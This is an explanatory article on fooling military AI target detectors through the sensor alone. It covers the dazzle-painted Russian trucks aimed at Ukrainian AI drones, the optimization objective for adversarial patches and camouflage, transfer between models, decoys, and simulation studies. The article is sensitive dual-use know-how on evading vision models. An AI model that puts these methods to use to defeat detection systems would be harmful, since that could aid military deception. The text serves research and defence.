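# Fooling military machine vision through the sensor alone: patches, camouflage and decoys, and why cybersecurity rules miss them

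## What it means to attack a machine through its sensor

Armed forces increasingly use machine-learning models to find and identify targets in video, thermal images and the returns of radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). A sensor-only attack is an attempt to make such a model err by changing the physical scene in front of the sensor. The attacker prints a pattern, repaints a vehicle or sets up a dummy, without gaining access to the system's hardware, software, data or network. Some of these methods adapt the ways armies have long hidden from human eyes. Newer ones come from adversarial machine learning, a branch of computer science that studies how to make trained models fail.

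The number of weapons open to such attacks is growing. In August 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *Smart weapons* that more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision were already striking targets. The ministry wants such software on every drone at the front.

### The painted trucks

Photographs of oddly painted Russian supply trucks began to appear on social media at the end of May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two schemes on Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of leaf-like swirls. In both, the white paint extends across the dark green bodywork, wheels and tyres. The schemes resemble the dazzle paint that the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British ships in 1917. Its clashing blocks made it hard for a submarine officer at a periscope to judge a ship's course and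 speed, while the truck paint is aimed mostly at software.

Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026) gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's account of how a drone strikes such a truck. An operator flies the drone to a chosen grid square, up to 200 kilometres behind the front. An onboard computer then takes over, and a model searches the live video for the visual patterns of military equipment. When it finds a match, the software puts a tracking marker on the object, locks on, and adjusts the flight controls until the drone dives.

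People can be involved at different points in this chain. In *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of Ukraine's First Corps Azov says the whole process can run without an operator, though the corps' policy leaves the decision to strike to a person. According to RFE/RL, an operator also picks the target for the Hornet, a US-made drone reported to cost about $6,000. The AI may flag the object first, and once the operator picks it, the drone flies itself into it.

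The model that searches for targets is a detector, which marks where objects are in the sensor data and assigns each a class and a confidence score. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) explains that a tracker instead stores an image of a target somebody has chosen and stays locked on while the target moves. A tracker does not need to classify the target as a truck, so once an operator has selected a striped truck, it may be as easy to follow as a green one. Newdick therefore supposes that the paint is meant for the search phase, before anything has locked on.

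The truck's owner can repaint it, cover it with a net, and choose where to park it and what to park it beside. He has no access to the detector's code, its weights (the internal numbers set by training), its training images, or the data link to the operator, so he can affect the detector only through the light that reaches its camera.

It is unknown whether the stripes have saved any trucks. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the drone's database would certainly affect the detector's performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that the paint pushes the trucks "out of distribution", meaning that they no longer resemble the images used to train the model. Both men were reasoning from how detectors work and reported no measurements. A human, however, can recognize a zebra-striped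 truck at once, and Newdick points out that Ukrainian engineers could train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like that. Humphreys expects any one scheme to work only until the model's makers have retrained it on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, after which the painters can change the pattern. Infrared cameras, especially at longer wavelengths, may barely detect the paint.

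### Scores, thresholds and errors

In an example with invented numbers, a detector draws a box around an ordinary green truck, labels it "truck" and gives it a confidence score of 0.8. The software discards any box that scores below its confidence threshold of 0.5, so this one appears on the operator's screen. The crew then paints the truck, and the same detector at the same height gives it 0.3, so the software discards the box. The truck is still in the picture, and an operator who stares at that stretch of road may well notice it, but nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

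The box matters more when the operator relies on it to find targets. In a Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda (2026), Vasyl Martyshchenko relays an enthusiastic description of such a system, in which the AI picks out a target from a kilometre away and puts a box on it when the person may not even see it. If the AI fails to mark a truck at that range, the operator could miss it too.

Many detectors calculate the score by multiplying two numbers. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of self-driving cars, describes the first as how likely the box is to contain any object and the second as how well the contents fit the class. A score of 0.8 might be 0.9 times 0.89. Paint that lowers the first number to 0.5 and the second to 0.6 reduces the score to 0.3, even though neither number is close to zero. A drone also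 films many frames as it approaches, so the paint has to keep the score low in most of them and from changing angles.

The drone's makers could lower the threshold to 0.25. The drone would then detect the truck again, along with every haystack, wreck and civilian van that scores above 0.25. These false detections are a serious problem on the roads in question because, as RFE/RL notes, military and civilian vehicles share them. De Cubber wants the list of targets kept narrow for that reason, so that a model trained on military buses, for example, does not extend its detections to school buses. A narrow list presumably also makes it easier to hide a vehicle by painting it. Even if the drone detects a distorted truck, Newdick observes, the detection might fall short of the level of confirmation needed for a strike.

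A detector can go wrong in several ways:

- A missed target (a false negative) is a real object that gets no box. This is what the painted truck's owner wants.
- A false alarm (a false positive) is a box where there is no real target. Somebody who builds a dummy launcher wants this one.
- A wrong class is a box in the right place with the wrong name, for instance a rocket launcher labelled as a bus.

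A detector can also draw a box in the wrong place. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) studies detectors for synthetic aperture radar, which builds pictures from radar echoes, and treats such offsets as another kind of failure. It reports missed targets as a share of all real objects and false alarms as a number per image. Reporting both is useful because an attack can raise one without changing the other.

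### Patches, camouflage and decoys

Three physical methods of attack recur in the literature. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern, computed by optimization, that makes a detector err when the patch is in view. It may cover only a small part of a vehicle. Adversarial camouflage is a computed pattern that covers most or all of an object and is meant to work from many angles. A decoy is an object built to pass for a real target. Finabel (2025), a European centre for cooperation between land armies, cites the US military definition of a decoy as an imitation meant to "deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation", which is broad enough to cover fooling both a human analyst and a detector.

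The zebra trucks fit this scheme imperfectly. Their paint covers the whole vehicle, like adversarial camouflage, but Newdick calls it improvised, and there is no public evidence that anyone used a model to design the stripes. This matters when reading laboratory results, because a pattern that a computer has tuned over thousands of steps may differ greatly in strength from one that a mechanic has put on with a roller.

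The Ukrainian ministry says its software distinguishes decoys from real equipment by geometry, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press, but it has published no error rates. If so, a decoy has to match real equipment in several respects at once, whereas paint only has to disrupt enough of the cues to lower the software's score below the threshold.

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI. The entry *Physical Countermeasures* lists printed patterns, disguises and decoys, as well as laser pointers and light bulbs, which can degrade the sensor itself. Shining a laser into a lens also requires no access to code, but it spoils the whole picture, and a human watching the feed would probably notice.

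The same drone can also be attacked without going through its sensor. In a network intrusion, an attacker gains unauthorized entry to the drone's computer or to the systems that control it. Poisoning corrupts the examples the model learns from, before the drone flies. Jamming drowns out a radio signal, such as satellite navigation or the video link, without changing the scene in front of the camera. Ukraine's drones have partly escaped jamming by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, which makes them more dependent on their cameras. The Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare made up only about a tenth of all efforts against drones.

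The painted truck is an example of what computer scientists call evasion, in which an attacker makes a trained model err by changing its input and leaves the model itself unchanged. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion, which happens after deployment, from poisoning, which happens during training. In *Hacking AI*, Lohn (2020) stressed that neither requires directly breaking into the machine-learning system. He altered a photograph of a Georgetown University building in ways too small for most people to notice. A common model had labelled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence, and it labelled the altered version a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. However, Lohn edited the image file, which the truck's owner cannot do. The paint has to fool the model despite distance, dust, shadow and the effects of the drone's own camera.

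### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate which changes to the input will lower the score. In a black-box attack, he doesn't know them. NIST also describes gray-box attacks, in which he might know the model's design but not its weights. NIST's black-box attacker may still be able to query the model by submitting images and seeing the outputs, and the better recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A truck crew painting its vehicle can't query the model at all, and learns whether the paint worked only after driving out, from whether a drone arrives.

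MITRE's catalogue *ATLAS* (2020) ranks access to a model from full knowledge of its internals down to presence in the place where its data is collected. Its entry *Physical Environment Access* covers the lowest level, where an attacker influences the model by changing the scene its sensor records.

An attacker at the bottom of the scale can still download a public detector, compute a pattern using full knowledge of its weights, and hope that the pattern also fools the detector in the drone. This is called transfer, and much of the argument about battlefield use is over how often it happens. Capturing a drone intact could make success more likely, because engineers who extracted its detector could compute patterns against that model directly. The Azov officer named the Hornet and the Darts but would not name other drones in use, because Russia had not yet obtained one. Lohn suggests that an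 attacker might also break into the company that designed the drone. Either way, the preparation involves someone's hardware or network, but the attack on the next drone still requires only a painted pattern.

### How researchers count success

Average precision rates a detector over a whole set of images, and studies of attacks report how far it falls. It combines precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of the real objects that it finds:

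precision = TP / (TP + FP)  recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Here TP is the number of correct boxes, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed objects. Evaluators rank the boxes by confidence and plot precision against recall as they go down the list. Average precision is the area under that curve. Suppose a picture holds two trucks, and the detector reports the first truck with confidence 0.9, mistakes a haystack for a truck at 0.85, and reports the second truck at 0.8. After the first box, recall is one half and precision is 1. After the third, recall is 1 and precision is two thirds. The area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. The mean of average precision over all classes is called mAP.

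A predicted box counts as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure, intersection over union, divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover together, and the usual minimum is 0.5. Before any attack, the radar detector in the 2026 study scores 96.7 percent with a minimum of 0.5, but 69.1 percent when the score is averaged over 0.5 and stricter minimums.

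Attack success rate is generally the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended error. Cao and colleagues define it as one minus the share of objects that the detector should find and still detects correctly under attack. If a detector should find ten trucks but finds only three when they carry a patch, the rate is 70 percent. Other studies count video frames, or count a wrong class as a success, so two rates are comparable only if their counting rules match.

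Both measures can mislead. Cao and colleagues found that a patch often breaks one large box into several small ones, or shrinks it to the upper half of a pedestrian. No box then overlaps the true outline by half, so average precision falls sharply and the attack counts as a success. But a car would still brake for half a pedestrian, and a drone could still aim at a truck if it had a box around only the cab. Their stricter measure counts an object as hidden only when no box touches it at all. By that measure, their own improved attack succeeded in at most 52 percent of images when they tried it on unfamiliar models. Even this measure counts a whole image as a success if one person in it is hidden. That suits road safety, where missing one pedestrian can be fatal, but in a convoy of ten trucks it would count the attack as a success even if nine were still detected.

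Average precision can also understate an attack. If paint lowered the second truck's score from 0.8 to 0.3 in the haystack example, the three boxes would stay in the same order. Average precision would therefore stay at 0.83 if the evaluators keep low-scoring boxes, as is common. But an operator whose screen hides boxes scoring below 0.5 would no longer see the truck marked.

### Two open questions

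DARPA's *SABER*, the outline of a Pentagon research programme on the security of battlefield AI, says that researchers have mostly tested such attacks in simulation or under "relatively pristine control". It adds that nobody has practically demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to fielded systems remain "largely unknown". The striped trucks are a practical attempt, but without a count of the painted and unpainted trucks that drones found or passed over, we cannot tell how well the stripes work.

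The other question is whether anyone is responsible for defending against these attacks and testing for them. DARPA concedes that the US military has limited ability to check its deployed AI systems for such weaknesses. Cybersecurity rules mostly cover unauthorized access and the integrity of code. A crew that paints its own truck gains no unauthorized access and alters no code, so it is far from clear which office would have to order the test.

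## Why a pattern or a decoy can mislead a detector

### Noise that people can hardly see

Research on these errors began with image classifiers, which give a whole picture one label without locating the objects in it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes a person could hardly see could make a network mislabel photographs it had previously labelled correctly. The paper called the altered pictures adversarial examples, and in one set the network labelled every one "ostrich".

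They found the changes by optimization. Given a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r for which

f(x + r) = l

where f is the classifier and every pixel value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. In training, a computer adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit the pictures. Here the weights stayed fixed and the computer adjusted the picture. The guide in both cases is the gradient, which in an attack gives, for each pixel, how much the output would shift if that pixel became slightly brighter.

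Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than changes computed to mislead it. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to images of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51 percent correctly. Much weaker computed changes reduced accuracy to zero.

Arithmetic explains part of the difference. A linear classifier only multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that such classifiers have the same weakness as deep networks. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.001, and an attacker shifts each value by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each shift lowers the score by only 0.00001, but together they lower it by 150,000 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1.5.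 Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.004.

### Why noise fails outside the computer

This attack requires control over every pixel after the camera has recorded it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study for the American research organization RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues consider it unlikely that an opponent could inject noise directly into a remote sensor. An opponent who had broken into the network that carries the images could inject noise there, but could also do more destructive things. A truck's owner controls its surface but not the pixels that show the road and the trees.

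Printing the noise on that surface does not solve the problem, because printers and cameras add their own errors. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) fooled face-recognition software with digital changes that averaged 1.7 units per pixel. When they printed and scanned a pattern, the average error was 22.9 units, more than thirteen times the size of those changes.

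In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found that a classifier still got a large share of their altered pictures wrong after they were printed and photographed with a phone. But the phone was close to the page and roughly square to it. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, the detector found signs with one kind of noise 45 percent as often as unaltered signs. At a metre and a half, it found them 96 percent as often. A coarser pattern, computed against a classifier, worked better at the longer distance. Each pattern seemed to suit a particular scale, and a car or drone moving closer passes through many scales. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an example that worked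 under most viewing conditions, and thought the phenomenon might prove a curiosity if nobody could.

### Computing a pattern for many views at once

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues answered the same month in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Their method, expectation over transformation, repeatedly draws several viewing conditions at random, works out how the object would look under each, and adjusts the surface to improve the average result. They used it to colour a 3D-printed turtle so that a classifier would label it a rifle. Of 100 photographs taken from many angles, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as some other wrong object, and 2 as a turtle. The wider the range of views the surface must work across, the more it generally has to change, and the easier the change is for a person to notice.

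In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues replaced only a small part of the picture and no longer tried to keep the change invisible. They computed the patch by placing it at random positions, sizes and rotations on many different photographs, so that it did not depend on any one background. An attacker can therefore compute such a patch without having seen the place where he will use it. In their test, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. After they laid the printed sticker on the table, the classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 percent confidence.

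Detectors looked harder to fool than classifiers, because they must find the box around each object themselves and cannot place it very accurately, which might disrupt a carefully placed pattern. But in December 2017, three of the four researchers behind the stop-sign tests made physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, although the changes had to be large (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). In April 2019, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé computed a patch about 40 centimetres square that hid the person holding it from a detector (*Fooling automated surveillance cameras*).

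### The objective

With small differences in detail, most later work on hiding objects solves the same problem. The attacker looks for the pattern P that makes this sum as small as possible:

E[ S( A(P, x, t) ) ] + α · N(P) + β · V(P)

- P is the pattern, a grid of coloured cells.
- x is a picture of the object without the pattern, drawn from a large collection.
- t is one viewing condition, meaning a combination of distance, angle and lighting, drawn from the range the attacker expects.
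- A(P, x, t) is the picture that results from placing the pattern on the object as it would look under condition t.
- S is the highest confidence score that the detector gives to any box for the object in that picture.
- E is the expected value, an average over pictures and viewing conditions in which likelier conditions count for more.
- N is the penalty for unprintable colours, and V is the penalty for fine detail.
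- α and β are numbers, usually set by trial and error, that fix how much the penalties count.

For N, Thys and colleagues take each cell's distance from the nearest colour that a printer can produce and add up the distances. V, known as total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring cells:

V(P) = Σ √( (p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))² )

Here p(i,j) is the value of the cell in row i and column j. In a strip of four cells coloured black, white, black, white, the value changes three times, so V is 3. For black, black, white, white, V is 1. Minimizing V therefore favours broad areas of colour, which survive blurring better than speckle. Sharif and colleagues had used both penalties for printed spectacle frames. They devised the colour penalty and took total variation from earlier work.

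A generic list of printable colours can be wrong for a particular printer. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, therefore printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and limited their decals to the colours their printer had reproduced. In simulation, this restriction weakened the attack against some models and strengthened it against others.

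The choice of S also matters. Many detectors multiply one number for "there is an object here" by another for the class. Thys and colleagues made separate patches to lower each number and pasted them onto photographs of pedestrians. The detector found 87 percent of the people with a patch of random noise, 78 percent with the patch that targeted the class number, and only 26 percent with the patch that targeted the object number. Lowering the class number tended to make the detector choose a different class, so it still drew a box.

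### A worked example

Suppose a truck's owner has three candidate patterns and expects a drone to see the truck in one of three equally likely ways. The scores in this table are invented.

| Pattern | From above, 50 m | From above, 150 m | From the side, 100 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

Pattern A is by far the best from directly above at 50 metres. A researcher who tested only that view would choose it, much as the makers of the printed stop signs tuned their noise to one scale. But A has the worst average across the three views, and with a confidence threshold of 0.5 the drone would mark the truck in the other two.

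The best pattern depends on which views the owner expects. If eight drones in ten came in low from above and one in ten took each of the other views, A's average would be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.185. B would average 0.315 and C 0.195, so A would now be the best choice. If the owner guesses the approach wrongly, even a perfectly optimized pattern can work poorly.

With equal weights and before penalties, the formula picks C because it has the lowest average score. But C leaves the truck detectable from the side, whereas B keeps the score below the threshold in all three views. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *R-PGA*, a paper on camouflage for cars, that averaging generally allows a pattern to fail badly in a few conditions. Their method searches for the combinations of angle, distance and lighting in which the pattern performs worst, and improves it there. That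 seems better for a truck that stays in view throughout a drone's approach, since a single bad angle may be enough for the drone to lock on.

### How many pixels a pattern covers

No calculation can use detail that the camera does not record. The relevant measure is ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. At 10 centimetres per pixel, a pattern 2 metres across covers 20 pixels in each direction, or 400 in all. At 30 centimetres per pixel, it covers about 7 by 7, or fewer than 50 pixels.

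A stripe pattern needs at least two pixels for each pair of light and dark stripes. The 2 metres can fit ten pairs at 10 centimetres per pixel and three at 30 centimetres. Finer stripes blend into an even tone. If the drone climbs to twice the height with the same camera, each pixel covers twice the width of ground and the pattern gets a quarter as many pixels.

Shrestha and colleagues build this limit into the computation. Their pattern has 256 cells across 2 metres, and their simulated camera records 5.6 centimetres per pixel. The number of cells that fall within the width of one pixel is

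256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17

so the camera would average away most of the detail in the design. They blur the pattern by a matching amount before they calculate its effect, and the finished design therefore does not depend on detail that would be lost.

Covering the whole vehicle helps a pattern stay visible from above. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a truck 8 metres long and 2.5 metres wide fills more than 200 pixels. The broad stripes on the Russian trucks should also remain visible from heights where a finely detailed patch would be a grey smudge, though visibility alone does not make them effective.

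At greater distances, a camera captures less detail of both the truck and the pattern. In the stop-sign tests, the detector found 65 percent of the unaltered printed signs at half a metre and 28 percent at a metre and a half. As a drone approaches, its detector may at first miss the truck with or without paint, then reach a range at which the paint covers enough pixels to affect detection.

### Exploiting what the model has learned

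*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers an influential explanation of why misleading patterns exist. It defines a feature as any number one can calculate from a picture. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) over pictures x is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker changes each picture in the worst way allowed. A truck's overall shape is probably a robust feature. A faint regularity in texture might be just as useful on ordinary pictures, but a small change could reverse its correlation with the label. Training rewards any feature that predicts the label, so a model learns both kinds.

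In one experiment, researchers altered each training picture slightly until a standard model gave it a chosen wrong label, then recorded that label as the true one. A picture that people would call a dog might now be labelled "cat", and nearly every label looked wrong to a human. A new model trained only on these pictures still did well on unaltered ones. The tiny changes must therefore have contained real information about what cats look like to a model, in a form that people cannot see.

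This accounts well for faint noise. A bold patch on a truck's roof may work differently, and researchers disagree about how. Brown and colleagues thought their sticker worked because a classifier must assign a single label, and the sticker was more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They expected a detector to label a toaster patch as a toaster without affecting its other detections. Shrestha and colleagues mapped which parts of an aerial picture contributed to the "vehicle" score. They found that their decal reduced the evidence for the vehicle underneath it rather than drawing the model's response towards itself.

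An attacker needs the target model's weights, or a good substitute for them, to compute an optimized pattern. Retraining on more ordinary pictures will not necessarily help the defender, because those pictures contain the brittle features and the model can learn them again. Retraining on pictures of the pattern itself is more promising. Zhang and colleagues say that once a defender has detected an attack, updating the model against that example is often trivial. The attacker must then compute a new pattern, preferably against the updated model, which he may not have.

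### Looking strange

The painted trucks probably work in a simpler way. Unusual paint can make a truck look unlike the trucks in a model's training pictures. The painter needs no optimization and no knowledge of the model beyond a rough idea of what those pictures lacked. The same mismatch can happen by accident. CNA (2020), an American research organization, describes a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla's autopilot failed to recognize a white truck against a bright sky, a situation that its training set did not contain.

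The drawback is that the painter does not control which error the detector makes. Zhang and colleagues filmed a Jeep from a drone and ran three models on the video. None had a class for Jeeps, and two were not designed for desert. Even without a patch, one model often labeled the Jeep a building, but all three still put a box around it in most frames. The unfamiliar setting produced wrong labels far more readily than missed targets, and a drone operator might well inspect a moving object labeled as a building.

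Random noise is a useful comparison because it is strange but not optimized. In tests by Thys and colleagues, a noise patch hid about 13 percent of people, while their best computed patch hid 74 percent. Part of any patch's effect comes from covering the object. Shrestha and colleagues found that covering explained most of their decals' effect on detectors. After they subtracted the effect of a control decal of the same size, their decals had raised no detector's failure rate by more than 2.6 percentage points.

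Humphreys expects retraining to defeat any one paint scheme, and a RAND simulation with radar images is consistent with this. In the simulation, small metal reflectors on vehicles cut a detector's mean average precision from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining on images with reflectors raised it to 56 percent.

### Supplying the features of a target

A decoy, by contrast, is built to get a high score from the detector. It reproduces the outline, proportions, shadows and, for a thermal camera, heat that the detector has learned to associate with a real launcher or truck. The builder needs to know which objects the opponent is looking for and through which sensors, but has little need of the model's weights, because any model that recognizes the real object must respond to at least some of the features a good copy reproduces.

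Within a small area, imitating an object works less well than a computed pattern. As a control, Brown and colleagues pasted an ordinary picture of a toaster onto photographs, and it fooled the classifiers much less often than their computed patch did at comparable sizes. A decoy compensates by being as large as the object it copies. Low resolution also helps, because the decoy's builder has fewer details to get right.

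Retraining can help a detector reject a decoy only if the sensor picks up some difference between the decoy and a real launcher. If the canvas wrinkles or the wheels are too thin, a model can be trained on pictures of captured decoys to reject them until the builder corrects the fault. But if a decoy and a real launcher produce the same image, the detector must give them the same score. Training it to ignore the decoy would also make it ignore the launcher, so the defender would need another sensor or source of information. Zhang and colleagues add that false alarms are a problem even when people catch them. Enough decoys can occupy all the available analysts, until the defender has to ignore the AI system.

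A pattern can also act as a decoy. One of the patches that Thys and colleagues computed to hide people came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the noise computed against several networks and found recognizable shapes in it, including a frog. Some of the noise masked features of the true class, and some added features of another class.

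### Why a pattern can work on a different model

Most attackers will not have the weights of the detector in the drone, so they depend on transfer, in which examples computed against one model also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues noticed this early on, when they trained networks on two separate halves of a set of handwritten digits. Many examples computed against a network trained on one half also fooled a network trained on the other. In a further test with six models, examples computed against one produced error rates of between 2 and 87 percent on the others. Transfer could also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Examples from one simple classifier produced an error rate of 87 percent on a very similar one, while examples from the second, which involved smaller changes, produced 12 percent on the first.

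Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the training data. Two models trained on similar pictures are likely to pick up similar brittle features, and a change that reverses those features will affect both. Other researchers emphasize how closely the models are related. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found strong transfer between smaller and larger versions of the same design. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied software that spots faked images. For one type of attack, transfer depended mostly on whether two detectors shared a backbone, the main body of the network. For another, it depended more on shared training data and pretraining, the general training a model receives before it is adapted to a task. If a drone maker adapts a free public model, attackers may therefore be able to use that model as a substitute for the finished detector,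 even if the maker keeps its own training pictures secret.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different cause. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features overlap, which they call superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. On normal pictures few features are active and the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once so that the interference adds up. In small test networks, more overlap made attacks more effective, and training on attacked pictures reduced the overlap. Gorton and Lewis could not control the overlap in a realistic network, so the evidence there is less direct. They think the idea can also explain transfer, but acknowledge that the field has no consensus on the basic mechanism.

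The disagreement matters to an attacker choosing a substitute model. *Defense That Attacks* reports that patterns computed against models hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked pictures) transfer better to a wide range of targets. It attributes this to the hardened models' reliance on recognizable parts of objects, which most models use. *RobustBlack* (2024) found that hardened substitutes made attacks on ordinary models less effective. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that attacks transferred well among hardened models but poorly outside that group. These studies used classifiers and edited images, so they don't show which substitute would work best for a pattern painted on a truck.

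An attacker can depend less on any one substitute model by averaging over several models as well as several views. Brown and colleagues computed a patch against four classifiers, and it also fooled a fifth not used in the computation. But a patch has to be considerably larger to fool an unfamiliar model reliably than to fool a known one in a single picture. Their printed patch had some effect on a commercial phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. Thys and colleagues optimized their patches against a single detector and found that the patches did not transfer well to detectors of a completely different design.

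## Tests on altered images and in simulation

Most researchers who design camouflage against detectors test it entirely on a computer, without painting a vehicle. They paste the pattern into existing photographs, or wrap it around a 3D model and have software render the scene. Both methods let them try thousands of views using only some computing time, but neither shows whether the pattern still works once it is printed, gets dirty or is seen through a real lens.

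### Patches on aircraft seen from above

Covering a parked aircraft with a net is hard to do quickly, so Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, tested whether a small patch could hide one from software instead. The team included staff from the Dutch defence ministry and TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They had in mind a system in which a detector searches drone footage and shows an operator only what it detects.

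They attacked a version of YOLOv2, an early member of a widely used family of fast detectors, that had already been trained on aerial pictures. The pictures came from a public collection of Google Earth and satellite images. The team used 2,200 of them to compute the patches and 850 to test them. Their objective in computing the patches was much the same as that of Thys and colleagues. Aircraft on the ground can point in any direction, so the team rotated the patch through a full circle during the computation, and the finished designs were mostly circular.

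The team counted as real only the aircraft that YOLOv2 had found in the unaltered pictures, so YOLOv2's average precision before the attack was 100 percent by definition. For comparison, they pasted patches of random noise of the same size onto the pictures.

Their large patch was a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the aircraft's bounding box, or 4 percent of its area. It reduced average precision to 5.6 percent, but a noise patch of the same size reduced it to 52.3 percent, so about half of the effect came from covering part of the aircraft. A patch a quarter as large reduced average precision to 37.8 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for a noise patch of the same size. The smaller patch hid fewer aircraft, but almost all of its effect came from the pattern.

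Laying the patch beside the aircraft would be more convenient, but it worked far less well, with average precision at 83.3 percent, against 99.0 percent with noise. Two smaller patches were no better than one with about the same total area. A version of the small patch in muted colours, meant to be less conspicuous, lost much of its effect. The patch designed for the small size also worked better than the large patch shrunk to that size, lowering average precision by 56 points compared with noise, rather than 23.6.

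Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect, but they did not print one or test any other detector. Later researchers studied printed patches, for example in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026).

### Finding the patch instead of the vehicle

A bright patch that hides an aircraft from one detector may be easy for another to find. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) pasted ten published patches, some of them from Adhikari and colleagues, onto satellite pictures and trained a detector to find them. It did so almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.999 out of 1. In a blog post, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Van Etten concluded that if a defender can spot such patches so easily, it hardly matters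 that they confuse aircraft detectors. But the detector was tested on the same ten patches it had trained on.

In the main experiment, which was harder, Van Etten computed 24 new patches to hide buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone pictures taken from many heights and angles. He made most of them partly transparent, hoping they would be harder to notice. The vehicles were often small, and even without patches the detector reached an average F1 of only 0.55. With patches, the average fell to 0.38, and the most effective patch lowered it to 0.25. Van Etten reported no results for noise patches, so we cannot tell how much of the drop came from simply covering the vehicles.

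A second detector, trained on ten of the 24 patches, then searched for all 24. Its average F1 was 0.68, so the patches were easier to find than the unpatched vehicles had been. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better, but they were also easier to find.

The patch detector averaged about 0.75 on the ten designs it had trained on and 0.73 on twelve unfamiliar ones, but scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on two black-and-white patches. One of these two was also the patch that hid vehicles best. Van Etten suspected that they looked too different from the training patches, and left open how large a collection of patches a defender would need.

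Both studies used detectors that are now several generations old, and small, flat patches have performed worse in later work. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested 23 published attacks against 48 detectors in a driving simulator. Attacks on person detection, mostly flat patches, reduced the detectors' average recall by less than 20 percent. Attacks on vehicle detection, many of which took the car's 3D shape into account, reduced it by up to 50 percent. Most researchers now work on patterns that cover a whole vehicle or a set of clothes.

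### Painting a whole truck

In *TACO*, Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024) computed a paint scheme for an M923, a US military truck, in the game engine Unreal Engine 5. They painted the body and tarpaulin, which make up about 80 percent of the visible surface, but not the wheels, bumper or exhaust. The simulated camera was between 5 and 35 metres away, much closer than a drone would usually be when it starts to search.

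The scheme reduced the average precision of YOLOv8, the model it was computed for, from 0.73 with plain paint to 0.01 in locations not used in the computation. Ordinary military camouflage raised it to 0.81. A texture of random pixels lowered it only to 0.67, so at these distances a strange-looking pattern did little to hide the truck unless it had been optimized.

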